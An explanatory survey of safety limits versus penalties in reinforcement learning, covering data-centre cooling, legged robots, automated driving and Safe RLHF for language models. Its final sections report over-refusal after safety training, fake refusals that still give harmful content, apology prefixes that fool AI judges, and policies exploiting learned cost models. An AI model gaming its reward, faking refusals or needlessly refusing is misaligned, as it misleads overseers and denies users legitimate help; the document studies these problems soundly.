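The method grew out of earlier work on Google's data centres, described in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018). That system also used neural networks to predict the effects of possible actions, and it chose the actions that minimised energy use within safety limits. The operators wrote one list of limits, and the local control system checked every instruction against its own list. The operators could take back control at any time.

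Energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level when the system took over direct control and about 30% below it nine months later. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of alternating days, since other things may have changed over the same period. Google chose to keep the system within a narrower operating range than necessary, which reduced the savings, and planned to widen it as the technology matured. The limits reflected both how far the operators trusted the controller and what the equipment could withstand.

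*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the two building tests as reinforcement learning but not Google's system, because no public source shows that it was more than predictive control. Luo and colleagues, however, call their core algorithm similar to Google's. Both systems minimised energy and restricted temperatures, so the classification does not affect which quantity was the objective and which was the limit.

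Several recent studies replace the temperature limit with a penalty. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) trains a controller on a detailed simulation of a real data centre. The centre's service contract requires air entering the servers to stay between 18 and 27°C, with a relative humidity of 30% to 60%, and the controller is penalised for any breach. In *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026), the temperature penalty is zero inside the permitted range. This resembles a limit, but as with the self-driving car's fixed penalty, the controller can still earn more reward by leaving the range if that saves enough energy.

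Such breaches are easier to spot when results report temperature and energy separately. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, reports both the percentage of time that groups of servers spend between 20 and 40°C and the power used for cooling. A learned controller that could not adjust individual valves kept servers in this range less of the time than a standard rule-based controller did. Versions that coordinated several controllers improved temperature control and reduced the cooling towers' power use.

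A system can also enforce a limit after the controller has chosen an action. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a method that first imitated an existing controller and then corrected unsafe actions had far fewer temperature breaches than one that relied on penalties in the reward, and still saved substantial power. The review also finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from working data centres. Companies are still running trials, and Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* describes one due to start in July 2026, in which a system predicts server temperatures and adjusts the cooling to match.

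### How firmly a limit can be defended

A limit is easier to defend if people outside the project can check where it came from. Anyone can check a motor rating by comparing the range in a robot's description file with the manufacturer's figures. The tolerated rate of breaches is harder to check. Kim and colleagues at KAIST chose their 2.5% rate themselves, and the *CaT* robot had no stated rate for its 3 Nm limit. With speed as a limit, the *CaT* robot spent 3.4% of its time over 3 Nm while climbing the platform. Whether that harms a motor depends on how far and for how long the torque is too high, and a percentage of time measures neither.

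The range of 18 to 27°C in the data-centre contract is firm for a different reason. The operator cannot change it without the customer's agreement, even if the servers would run well at 28°C. The contract does not determine whether a controller should learn to stay within the range through a limit or a penalty.

Comfort is harder to measure. Building managers know from experience what keeps people comfortable, but many of their limits applied to water in pipes, which occupants don't feel. Luo and colleagues infer that occupants were as comfortable as before because the plant respected the managers' limits. This inference is reasonable but indirect. The team could revise limits during the project because a limit that is only a proxy for comfort should change if it rules out ordinary operation.

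Limits based on an engineer's taste are the easiest to dispute. The KAIST robots had to follow a chosen gait and lift their feet to a set height. *LoComposition* (2026), which also trains a four-legged robot, keeps hardware limits but sets no targets for step height or footfall timing, because it treats these as preferences rather than requirements for using the robot. Its robot instead learns a gait that suits the terrain ahead by minimising energy use. Two further limits on the KAIST robots, for sliding feet and uncommanded body motion, came from training logs. Such limits can stop a new policy from moving worse than earlier ones, but they do not show how much sliding is harmful.

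A limit based on stylistic preference can also make a robot exceed its hardware limits more often. Chane-Sane and colleagues wanted Solo-12 to keep its body level and its hips straight, but applied these limits only on flat ground. When they applied them everywhere, the robot crossed 34% of obstacles instead of 79%, because it has to tilt its body to climb. It also exceeded its torque limit 3.7% of the time, compared with 0.5% when the style limits applied only on flat ground.

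## Crashes and safe following distance in automated driving

A tolerable crash rate for a self-driving car isn't listed in a description file the way a motor's torque limit is, so the designer has to choose one. A designer who adds a penalty for crashes to the reward instead of setting a limit still chooses a rate, often without noticing.

### The crash rate inside a reward

Suppose a car earns 10 points for each kilometre and loses 1,000 for a crash. If it crashes once every 100 km, it earns nothing on average, the same as if it stayed parked. This reward therefore favours driving over parking for any car that crashes less often than that.

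Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, calculated this break-even rate for rewards in published research. They compared three trips: the car stays parked, crashes halfway, or arrives safely. If G is the total reward for a trip, the break-even probability p of arriving safely satisfies

G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

and the distance per crash is

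(p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the trip

The 0.5 is the half-trip before the crash. On a 10 km trip in the example above, arriving earns 100 points and crashing halfway earns 50 − 1,000 = −950. The ratio p / (1 − p) is then 9.5, so the reward from 9.5 safe trips offsets one crash, which works out to one crash per 100 km.

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers and examined ten closely, nine of which gave enough detail for the calculation. In seven of those nine, a car would score higher by crashing halfway than by staying parked. In the example, this would happen with any crash penalty below 50 points, because the car has already earned 50 by the halfway mark.

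Under the other two rewards, parking scored higher than a certain crash, but driving could still score higher than parking even with very frequent crashes. For comparison, the researchers estimated the collision rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying the rate of police-reported collisions for that age group by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as that estimate and still score higher than a parked one. One of the nine came from a racing video game, so real-world standards don't apply to it.

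The weights in these rewards are probably weak evidence of what their designers considered safe. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent drove satisfactorily.

A low crash penalty may help a car learn to drive. According to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, human drivers there have 3.77 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, or one per 427,000 km. For a car with that crash rate to break even, the reward in the example would need a penalty of 4.27 million points, compared with 100 for a successful trip. With a penalty that large, a car that still crashes every few kilometres would learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, though,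 this penalty ends at a value that the designer must choose in advance. A limit on crashes has no break-even point, because it rules out any car that exceeds it, however much reward the car collects.

These rewards date from 2017 to 2020, so we can't use them to judge the cars now in service. Driverless taxis have since covered hundreds of millions of miles, and regulators ask manufacturers to demonstrate a level of safety directly. A company now has to measure crashes separately, whatever reward it uses in training.

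### Why crashes are a poor training signal

If crashes are the only cost, a car on real roads gets very little data to learn from. Even at the average human rate, it would have one injury crash per 265,000 miles. Simulated cars can crash as often as training requires, as the robots in Safety Gym did, but the simulator may misrepresent what causes crashes. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that a simulator can predict one policy's crash rate accurately and still fail on the next, because the new policy might do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulator doesn't model that confusion.

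The rarity of fatal crashes also makes it hard to check a finished system. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye put the human rate at one fatality per million hours, or about 30 million miles at 30 mph. A car with this rate has a 37% chance of driving 30 million miles without a fatal crash, so a clean record over that distance is weak evidence that a car is safer than a human driver. They wanted a rate a thousand times lower, which would take about 30 billion miles to test. Any change to the planning software would mean starting the test again.

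A crash cost also misses dangerous driving that hasn't yet caused a crash. A car might tailgate for an hour before the driver in front brakes, and the crash cost stays at zero for that hour, or indefinitely if nobody brakes. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) adds that crash reports lack information on what the people involved were doing before the crash, and that waiting for crashes means acting only after the harm is done.

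Finally, crashes differ in severity. In 41% of the crashes that Waymo reports to the American regulator, excluding those involving pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Such crashes usually cause only dents and scratches, but an indicator cost would count each the same as a fatal crash. Counting only serious crashes avoids this problem but makes the signal even rarer.

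### A minimum following distance

The alternative is to count how often the car leaves a safety envelope, such as a minimum distance from the vehicle ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derive this distance as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for careful driving. They assume that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car may still be accelerating during its response time, and then brakes less hard than the front car. The minimum distance between them is

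d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than B.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 m and speeds up to 21.5 m/s before it brakes, then needs another 57.8 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m. The minimum distance is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 m.

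This distance is enough because once the rear car is faster, the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or once both have stopped, and the formula keeps it above zero in both cases. If the gap falls below d_min, the rear car must limit its acceleration to a during the response time, then brake at b or harder until the distance is safe again. A car that always does this never hits the one in front, as long as the front car brakes no harder than B and does not reverse.

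The result depends heavily on the assumptions. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of these rules, uses a shorter response time and a lower acceleration. The table compares these values with three other choices, all at 20 m/s.

| Assumptions | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| The values above | 43 m |
| Response time of 0.3 s and acceleration of 2 m/s² | 34 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 24 m |
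| Front car stops instantly | 68 m |

The last row describes a driver who treats every car ahead as a stationary obstacle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that driving this way would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They argue that regulators should choose the values, because the values determine what drivers may assume about each other.

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, already sets a minimum time to collision for some manoeuvres. One is turning into a road where approaching traffic has priority. The minimum is based on an approaching driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at no more than 3 m/s². Manufacturers can use other values if they document and justify them.

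A designer can turn following distance into an indicator cost by counting the time steps in which the gap is below d_min. Suppose two cars follow the same vehicle at 20 m/s for ten minutes, one 45 m behind it and the other 15 m behind. Both arrive on time without a crash, so their rewards and crash costs are the same. If d_min is between 15 m and 45 m and there are ten steps a second, the first car has a following-distance cost of 0 and the second has a cost of 6,000.

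Counting short gaps can penalize a car for what other drivers do. If someone cuts in 20 m ahead, the gap is suddenly too short, but under RSS the car behind is at fault only if it then fails to respond properly. A designer could therefore count these failures instead, though this requires a record of when each gap became unsafe and how hard the car then braked.

### What the distance leaves out

A car can keep 43 m from the vehicle in front and still run a red light, pull out in front of a cyclist or swerve across lanes. The formula covers only the first of the five RSS rules, which forbids hitting anyone from behind. The other four concern cutting in, right of way, places with poor visibility, and avoiding a crash when the car can do so without causing another. A car could also stay within a limit on short gaps by driving so slowly that it blocks traffic.

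Keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead does not protect a car from being hit from behind. Of about 180 injury crashes in Waymo's data, 88 were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. That is 48% fewer than the human benchmark, whereas injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% fewer. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the 88 include any in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind.

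The formula also needs accurate information about the road. A car that can brake at only 1 m/s² on ice needs 200 m to stop from 20 m/s, compared with 50 m at 4 m/s². *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues that using a single worst-case distance for every road would produce a car that few people want to use. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different values for wet or icy roads, but the car must then recognise the ice. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* adds that a change in conditions can put two cars in danger even if both were following the rules.

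Knox and colleagues object more generally to rewarding a style of driving instead of its results. At least 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed did this, for example by penalising lane changes or rewarding distance from other vehicles. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

A following-distance cost also specifies how the car should drive, but it does less harm as a limit than as part of the reward, because a car within its budget gains nothing by falling further back. With a very tight budget, however, the car might not close the gap in front even to escape a lorry skidding towards it from behind.

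Human drivers often leave less space than recommended. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) compared recorded American traffic with the three-second rule, which means a gap of 60 m at 20 m/s, and found that drivers fell short of it by around 10% on average. An automated car that never broke this rule would drive more cautiously than the traffic around it, and other drivers might keep cutting into the gap.

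### How well breaches predict crashes

Road-safety researchers have long used near misses as an early warning, often measuring them by time to collision, which is the time until two vehicles would meet if both kept their present speed and direction. If a car is 10 m behind another and closing at 5 m/s, the time to collision is 2 seconds. If both travel at the same speed, it is infinite, even with a gap of 5 m. Time to collision therefore doesn't detect tailgating at a steady speed, whereas a measure based on the RSS distance would count every second of it.

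*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) concludes that such measures are reliable for ranking events by severity but not for estimating the absolute risk of a crash. Many events with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely, and researchers disagree on which threshold marks real danger. The correlation between near misses and crashes also varies with the setting, the threshold and the study design.

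The RSS example suggests why so many breaches end safely. The safe distance of 43 m is calculated for a rear car that brakes at only 4 m/s². If it could brake at 8 m/s², like the car in front, it would need about 14 m. The car that stayed 15 m behind in the earlier example would then stop just in time, even though it had been too close for ten minutes under the RSS rule.

*Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) makes a similar criticism of measures like time to collision. These measures are easy to compute, need no training data and have a clear physical meaning, but their values come from assumptions about motion rather than data on actual collisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that the link between near-accidents and accidents holds in the rare, difficult cases that matter most for a car that already handles ordinary traffic well.

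Counts of steps with a short gap can rank policies by how dangerous they are in the same traffic, so the counts are useful for training. But a limit of 1% on such steps does not imply any particular number of crashes per million miles, and that number could change when the car moves from a motorway to a city. The designer still has to count crashes to find out what the limit achieves.

### A planner with a graded safety cost

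*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, a 2023 conference paper released again in December 2025, trains a policy with an early-warning cost and then counts crashes. Its planner repeatedly calculates the best steering and acceleration for the next few moments. To be fast, it searches only near a starting plan, normally its previous one, so it can miss a better option such as changing lanes. The researchers therefore trained the policy on a CMDP and used the route it proposed as the starting plan.

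The reward favours a speed of 25 m/s in the right-hand lane. The cost depends on a safety index, which is positive in unsafe states:

φ = (σ + x_min)ⁿ − xⁿ − kẋ

Here x is the distance to another vehicle, x_min is the minimum distance, and ẋ is the rate at which the distance changes, which is negative when the vehicles are getting closer. The designers choose σ, n and k. Suppose n = 1, k = 1 and σ + x_min = 10 m. A steady gap of 15 m gives an index of −5, which is safe. If the gap is 15 m but shrinking at 8 m/s, the index is +3.

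The cost at each step compares the index before and after it:

c = max(φ_after − max(φ_before − η, 0), −0.1)

where η is a small required improvement. From a safe state, the car incurs a positive cost only if it enters an unsafe one. From an unsafe state, it incurs a cost unless the index falls by at least η. With η = 0.1, a rise from 3 to 3.4 costs 0.5, while a fall from 3 to 2.5 earns the maximum credit of 0.1. Like the RSS rule on proper response, this cost tolerates a dangerous gap as long as the car is correcting it. The cap on the credit keeps the car from becoming too cautious.

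The budget is d, but the paper does not report its value. The Lagrange multiplier varies with the state, as in the Minitaur tests with a minimum speed.

The researchers tested each method in 1,000 runs on a simulated three-lane highway, in light and in dense traffic. They counted actual collisions and departures from the road instead of measuring the training cost.

| Method | Failed runs, light traffic | Failed runs, dense traffic | Total reward, dense traffic |
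|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 30.8% | 54.0% | −4,499 |
| Planner alone | 62.5% | 78.8% | −334 |
| SRMPC | 21.5% | 35.3% | −1,211 |

SRMPC had the fewest failures in both cases, with an average speed close to the target. It still failed in more than a fifth of runs in light traffic, even though the other vehicles never changed lanes. It improved on two weak methods but is far from safe enough for real roads.

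The last column shows why the researchers needed to count crashes separately. The planner alone crashed most often in dense traffic but had the best total reward. Every step in this test earns zero or less, and a crash ends the run, so a car that crashes early avoids many negative steps. The planner also had the best average reward per step, at −2.4 compared with −4.0 for SRMPC. Judged by the reward alone, it would have been the best method in dense traffic. (The reward used in training was never negative, so it did not make crashing early attractive.)

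### Fatality rates in EU law

A training algorithm cannot calculate the acceptable number of deaths. EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires the manufacturer to define it, taking account of accident data, the performance of carefully driven vehicles and the state of the technology. A footnote suggests a rate of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one in ten million hours, for bringing automated vehicles to market.

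This figure is indicative, not a legal limit. According to guidance from the EU's Joint Research Centre, it comes from overall European accident data and does not reflect how well competent and careful drivers perform. Manufacturers may also use a different measure, such as injuries, collisions or impact energy. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, which amended the rules in March 2026 to cover automated parking, left the footnote unchanged.

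A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would drive 3.65 million hours a year. At the human rate that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use, 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour, the fleet would be involved in three or four deaths a year. At the EU's indicative rate, it would be involved in one death about every three years, and at the 10⁻⁹ that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose, one every 274 years. The highest rate is 1,000 times the lowest, and a car maker could defend any of the three as a target.

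Whether the rate is per hour or per mile also matters. At 30 mph, a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour means one death per 300 million miles. At 15 mph, it means one per 150 million miles, so a slower vehicle can meet the same hourly rate with twice as many deaths over the same distance.

The European Transport Safety Council objected to this arrangement in its comments on the draft regulation. It argued that regulators should set acceptable levels of safety and manufacturers should show that they meet them. Under the current rules, the manufacturer, which gains from looser limits, proposes the criteria, and an authority assesses them before approving a vehicle.

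### Which human driver to compare with

Waymo publishes the most detailed comparison between automated and human driving. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table gives the number of vehicles involved in crashes per million miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
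| Airbag released in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The benchmark comes from police crash records for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also adjusts for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the difference would still be 74%, so the adjustment accounts for only part of the difference.

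Even this record is too short to test the EU's indicative rate. At an average of 30 mph, 271.3 million miles takes about nine million hours. Over that time, a fleet that exactly met the rate would have 0.9 deaths on average and a 40% chance of none. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance.

A city's result can depend on what a study counts. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The study found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers across four cities, but a higher rate in Austin. Waymo's own data, which cover a longer period, show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin than the benchmark.

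Waymo's benchmark covers all drivers in the area, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo says this comparison shows how its cars change the present level of safety. In other work, it compares its cars with an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger. It has no crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. Waymo also says that it uses a separate internal process, not the public comparison, to decide whether its cars are safe enough before it releases new software.

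Comparing Waymo with careful drivers instead of average ones would reduce its advantage but might not remove it. If careful drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs. Only drivers with less than 18% of the average rate would do better than Waymo.

The choice of benchmark could decide whether a weaker system passes. Suppose a car has two injury crashes per million miles in cities where the average driver has 3.77 and careful drivers have 1.5. The car has 47% fewer crashes than the average driver, but it would fail against careful drivers. The average-driver benchmark allows more than twice as many crashes as the careful-driver benchmark.

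New international rules, adopted by a United Nations forum in June 2026, set the stricter standard. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that an automated system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The January draft, described in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, specified a "competent and careful" driver. The version for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries on 30 July, and they will adopt it after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

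The standard of a "competent and careful driver" does not specify a crash rate. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (May 2026) proposed that manufacturers explain how they determine that standard, accounting for differences between countries. They could model a reference driver or describe the behaviour they expect of one. Under that proposal, two manufacturers could apply the same standard but assume different reaction times, and so accept different numbers of crashes.

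## Language models with a learned harm score

A sensor can count a robot's collisions, but no instrument measures the harm in a paragraph of text. A developer who wants a separate cost for a language model therefore has to train a second model to predict how harmful people would find each response. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Safe RLHF* and limited the average predicted harm.

The starting point was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual version, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The language model is the policy, each action adds a word or part of one, and the reward model scores the response once it is complete.

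### Two rankings and a safety label

In Safe RLHF, annotators first label each response as safe or unsafe. A safe response must carry no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. They then rank two responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

Suppose a user asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness than a refusal that mentions the legal risks, but lower for harmlessness. The reward therefore favours compliance even with a terrible request, and only the cost counts against it.

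Dai and colleagues also asked annotators for a single overall preference. Annotators agreed with each other 61.7% of the time, compared with 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for harmlessness when they ranked the two separately. Annotators choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time, so even the separate rankings were noisy. Ordinary RLHF on the overall preferences made the model more helpful but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. That comparison changed both the training method and the labels, so it doesn't show how much the labels alone contributed.

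### How the labels fix the zero point

The reward model learns only from comparisons, using the same Bradley–Terry formula that Li and colleagues tested on robots. The cost model needs more than comparisons, because a cost limit requires a fixed zero and the formula uses only the difference between two scores. Cost scores of 1 and 3 give an 88% chance that people find the second response more harmful, and so do scores of −4 and −2. Since annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, all the scores for one prompt could shift by the same amount without changing any prediction.

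Dai and colleagues fix the zero by adding two terms to the training loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

Here C₁ is the score of the more harmful response, C₂ is the score of the other, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The label s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. If both responses are safe, the last two terms add 4.36 to the loss for scores of 3 and 1, but 0.15 for scores of −2 and −4. Training therefore pushes the scores of safe responses below zero and those of unsafe responses above it.

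The label terms also give the score a unit, since σ(C) is the modeled probability that a response is unsafe. A score of 0 means 50%, and −3 means about 5%. On test data from the first round, the cost model ranked 74.5% of pairs correctly and put 95.6% of responses on the correct side of zero. In the next two rounds, about 85% of responses were on the correct side.

### The budget in training

Ideally, every response would score zero or less. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average score instead. The budget was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the second and third. A Lagrange multiplier enforces it through the update

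ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(average cost − budget)

where α is a step size and the average covers recent responses. If α = 0.04, λ = 0.5, the budget is −3 and the average cost is −1, then ln λ rises by 0.04 and λ becomes about 0.52. Training gives the reward a weight of 1 / (1 + λ) and the cost a weight of λ / (1 + λ), so at λ = 0.5 the reward has two-thirds of the total weight. A further penalty discourages the language model from drifting far from the version that began the round.

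This budget is harder to interpret than a limit of 1% on time in lava. An average score of −3 can result from different percentages of unsafe responses, because the average also depends on how far below zero the safe responses score.

### Results for a 2023 model

The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a chat model with seven billion parameters, for three rounds. In each round, annotators judged new responses from the current model, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models on these judgements. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers looked for prompts that drew harmful responses from the model and added them to the training set.

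Human annotators found 53.1% of Alpaca-7B's test responses harmful, compared with 2.5% for the final model. In human comparisons, the final model's Elo score was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 89% and 80% of direct comparisons. The final model is far weaker than current ones, and the tests covered single questions, not conversations.

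Dai and colleagues compared the adjusted multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4 still judged the results worse than those of Safe RLHF. A weight between 2 and 5 might have done better.

### Very safe answers can offset unsafe ones

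In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), Peng, Guo and colleagues object to the limit on average cost because it allows "safety compensation", in which safe answers offset unsafe ones. For example, if a model answers two prompts with costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets a budget of 0 even though its second answer is unsafe.

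If every safe answer scored −10 and every unsafe one scored 5, a budget of 0 would allow two-thirds of answers to be unsafe. Lowering the budget to −3 would still allow 47%. An indicator cost for unsafe answers would avoid this, because safe answers could not offset unsafe ones.

Peng and colleagues replace each cost C with max(C, 0), so the two answers in their example count as 0 and 5. They then require these values to average zero, which is possible only if no answer scores above zero. During training, every response affects the helpfulness part of the update, and only unsafe responses add a penalty. The weight on that penalty can rise to a set maximum but never falls.

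They tested the method on Alpaca-7B and the newer, smaller Llama 3.2-3B, using the cost model that Dai and colleagues released. For Alpaca-7B, the Safe RLHF row in the table gives results for the released first version of the Safe RLHF model, not the final one.

| Model and training | Change in helpfulness score | Average cost | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before training | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
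| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Limit on each response | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B before training | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Limit on each response | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF version of Llama had an average cost far below zero, yet nearly a quarter of its responses scored as unsafe. Limiting the cost of each response, rather than the average, reduced that share to less than a tenth and slightly raised the helpfulness score. In a separate test, Peng and colleagues chose training prompts on which Alpaca-7B already had an average cost below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with a limit on the average cost did not make the model safer, but training with a limit on each response's cost did.

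The new method still does not make every response safe. It also depends more on the zero point. It does not penalize a harmful response that the cost model wrongly scores at −1, and it always penalizes a harmless one that the model scores at 1.

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) propose comparing a model's whole range of costs with that of a reference model. Ideally, the new model's cost would be no higher at any percentile, so its worst responses would be no more harmful than the reference model's worst. The constraint they use in training is weaker because it adds up the improvements and ignores the percentiles that get worse. Suppose the reference model's costs are −2, 0 and 2, and the new model's are −12, 0 and 8. The constraint counts the improvement of 10 at the safe end but ignores the increase of 6 at the harmful end. They also propose giving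 more weight to the harmful end, which makes such a result less attractive. They report that their method produces less harmful responses than Safe RLHF, with competitive helpfulness.

Another successor keeps the average but tests it more carefully. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set aside some prompts and accept a trained model only if

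average cost + t × standard deviation / √(number of prompts) ≤ 0

where t depends on the chosen confidence level. With 1,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 10 and 95% confidence, a model with an average cost of −0.5 fails, because the left-hand side is 0.02. If a model fails, the method returns no model. This guards against a lucky sample, but very safe answers can still offset unsafe ones. The method also drops the safe and unsafe labels from the cost model's training. Without them, comparisons alone do not determine where zero lies, so it's unclear what level of harm the test rules out.

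### Errors in the cost model

Even with the labels, the zero point can be wrong. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) point out that k responses to one prompt produce k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so five responses produce ten comparisons and five labels. When all the responses are safe, the comparisons still push up the score of the least safe one, and Pandit and colleagues construct an example in which that score ends up above zero.

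They also found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to alarming words. It gave an unsafe score to a response that called social engineering dangerous and unethical and told the user not to attempt it. Of 1,000 Safe RLHF responses, the cost model rated only 94 as safe, while human experts rated at least 714 as safe. This is hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' finding that the cost model rated 90.6% of responses from the Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B as safe. The two teams used different prompts, but the gap is so large that the figure of 94 needs an independent check.

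Pandit and colleagues replaced the cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 responses labeled safe or unsafe. They also replaced the multiplier with a fixed penalty on the amount by which the average cost exceeds the budget. Ramirez and colleagues criticize fixed penalties but exempt this kind, because it keeps the budget in the problem. In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, the new model beat Safe RLHF 59% of the time on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness, counting each tie as half a win. Dai and colleagues had found that a plain safety classifier reduced harm much less than their cost model did. Pandit and colleagues also changed the data and the penalty, so their result does not settle which type of cost model is better.

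### How separate the two scores are

The delivery robot's contact sensor and parcel count are likely to fail for different reasons. In Safe RLHF, by contrast, the reward and cost models learn from the same annotation team's judgements of the same responses, and both start from the language model LLaMA-7B.

The two scores measure different things. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced the annotation scheme, found no significant correlation between the helpfulness score and the safety label. But the reward and cost models may still be wrong on the same pairs. In the first round of Safe RLHF, the reward model misranked 21.9% of test pairs and the cost model 25.5%. If the errors were independent, the models would both be wrong on about 5.6% of pairs, and if the errors overlapped as much as possible, on 21.9%. Dai and colleagues do not report the overlap. It matters because training favours responses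 that the models score as both more helpful and less harmful than they are.

A refusal usually carries little risk, so it can score as harmless even when the request was innocent. The cost has no term for needless refusals, so only the helpfulness reward discourages them. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) counts refusals of 500 harmless queries separately from refusals of harmful ones. It reports that most models refuse too much after safety training, and that its own method still does so in some settings.

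Some responses only look like refusals. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, the first Safe RLHF model said it couldn't answer and then discussed several weapons. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested whether refusal language misleads automated judges. They added an apology and a statement of refusal to the start of a response, left the rest unchanged, and asked 11 language models which version was safer. Nine favoured the version with the apology, including GPT-4 Turbo, which favoured it by a net 97% of comparisons. In a more realistic test, they compared responses from two models, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Adding apologies to one model's responses raised its win rate by 15 percentage points.

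These judges were general-purpose language models, so the test is only indirect evidence about the Safe RLHF cost model, which sometimes makes the opposite error and scores a genuine refusal as unsafe. The test is more relevant to the comparison with fixed weights, where GPT-4 was the only judge, so a method that produced more apologies could have looked safer than it was.

### Training against a learned cost

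Unlike a contact sensor's count, a learned cost can become less accurate when a language model is trained to keep it low, because the language model may find harmful responses that the cost model scores as safe. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same problem for rewards. A reward model can fit its data well and still be a poor training target, since training steers the language model toward responses whose predicted score is higher than their true value.

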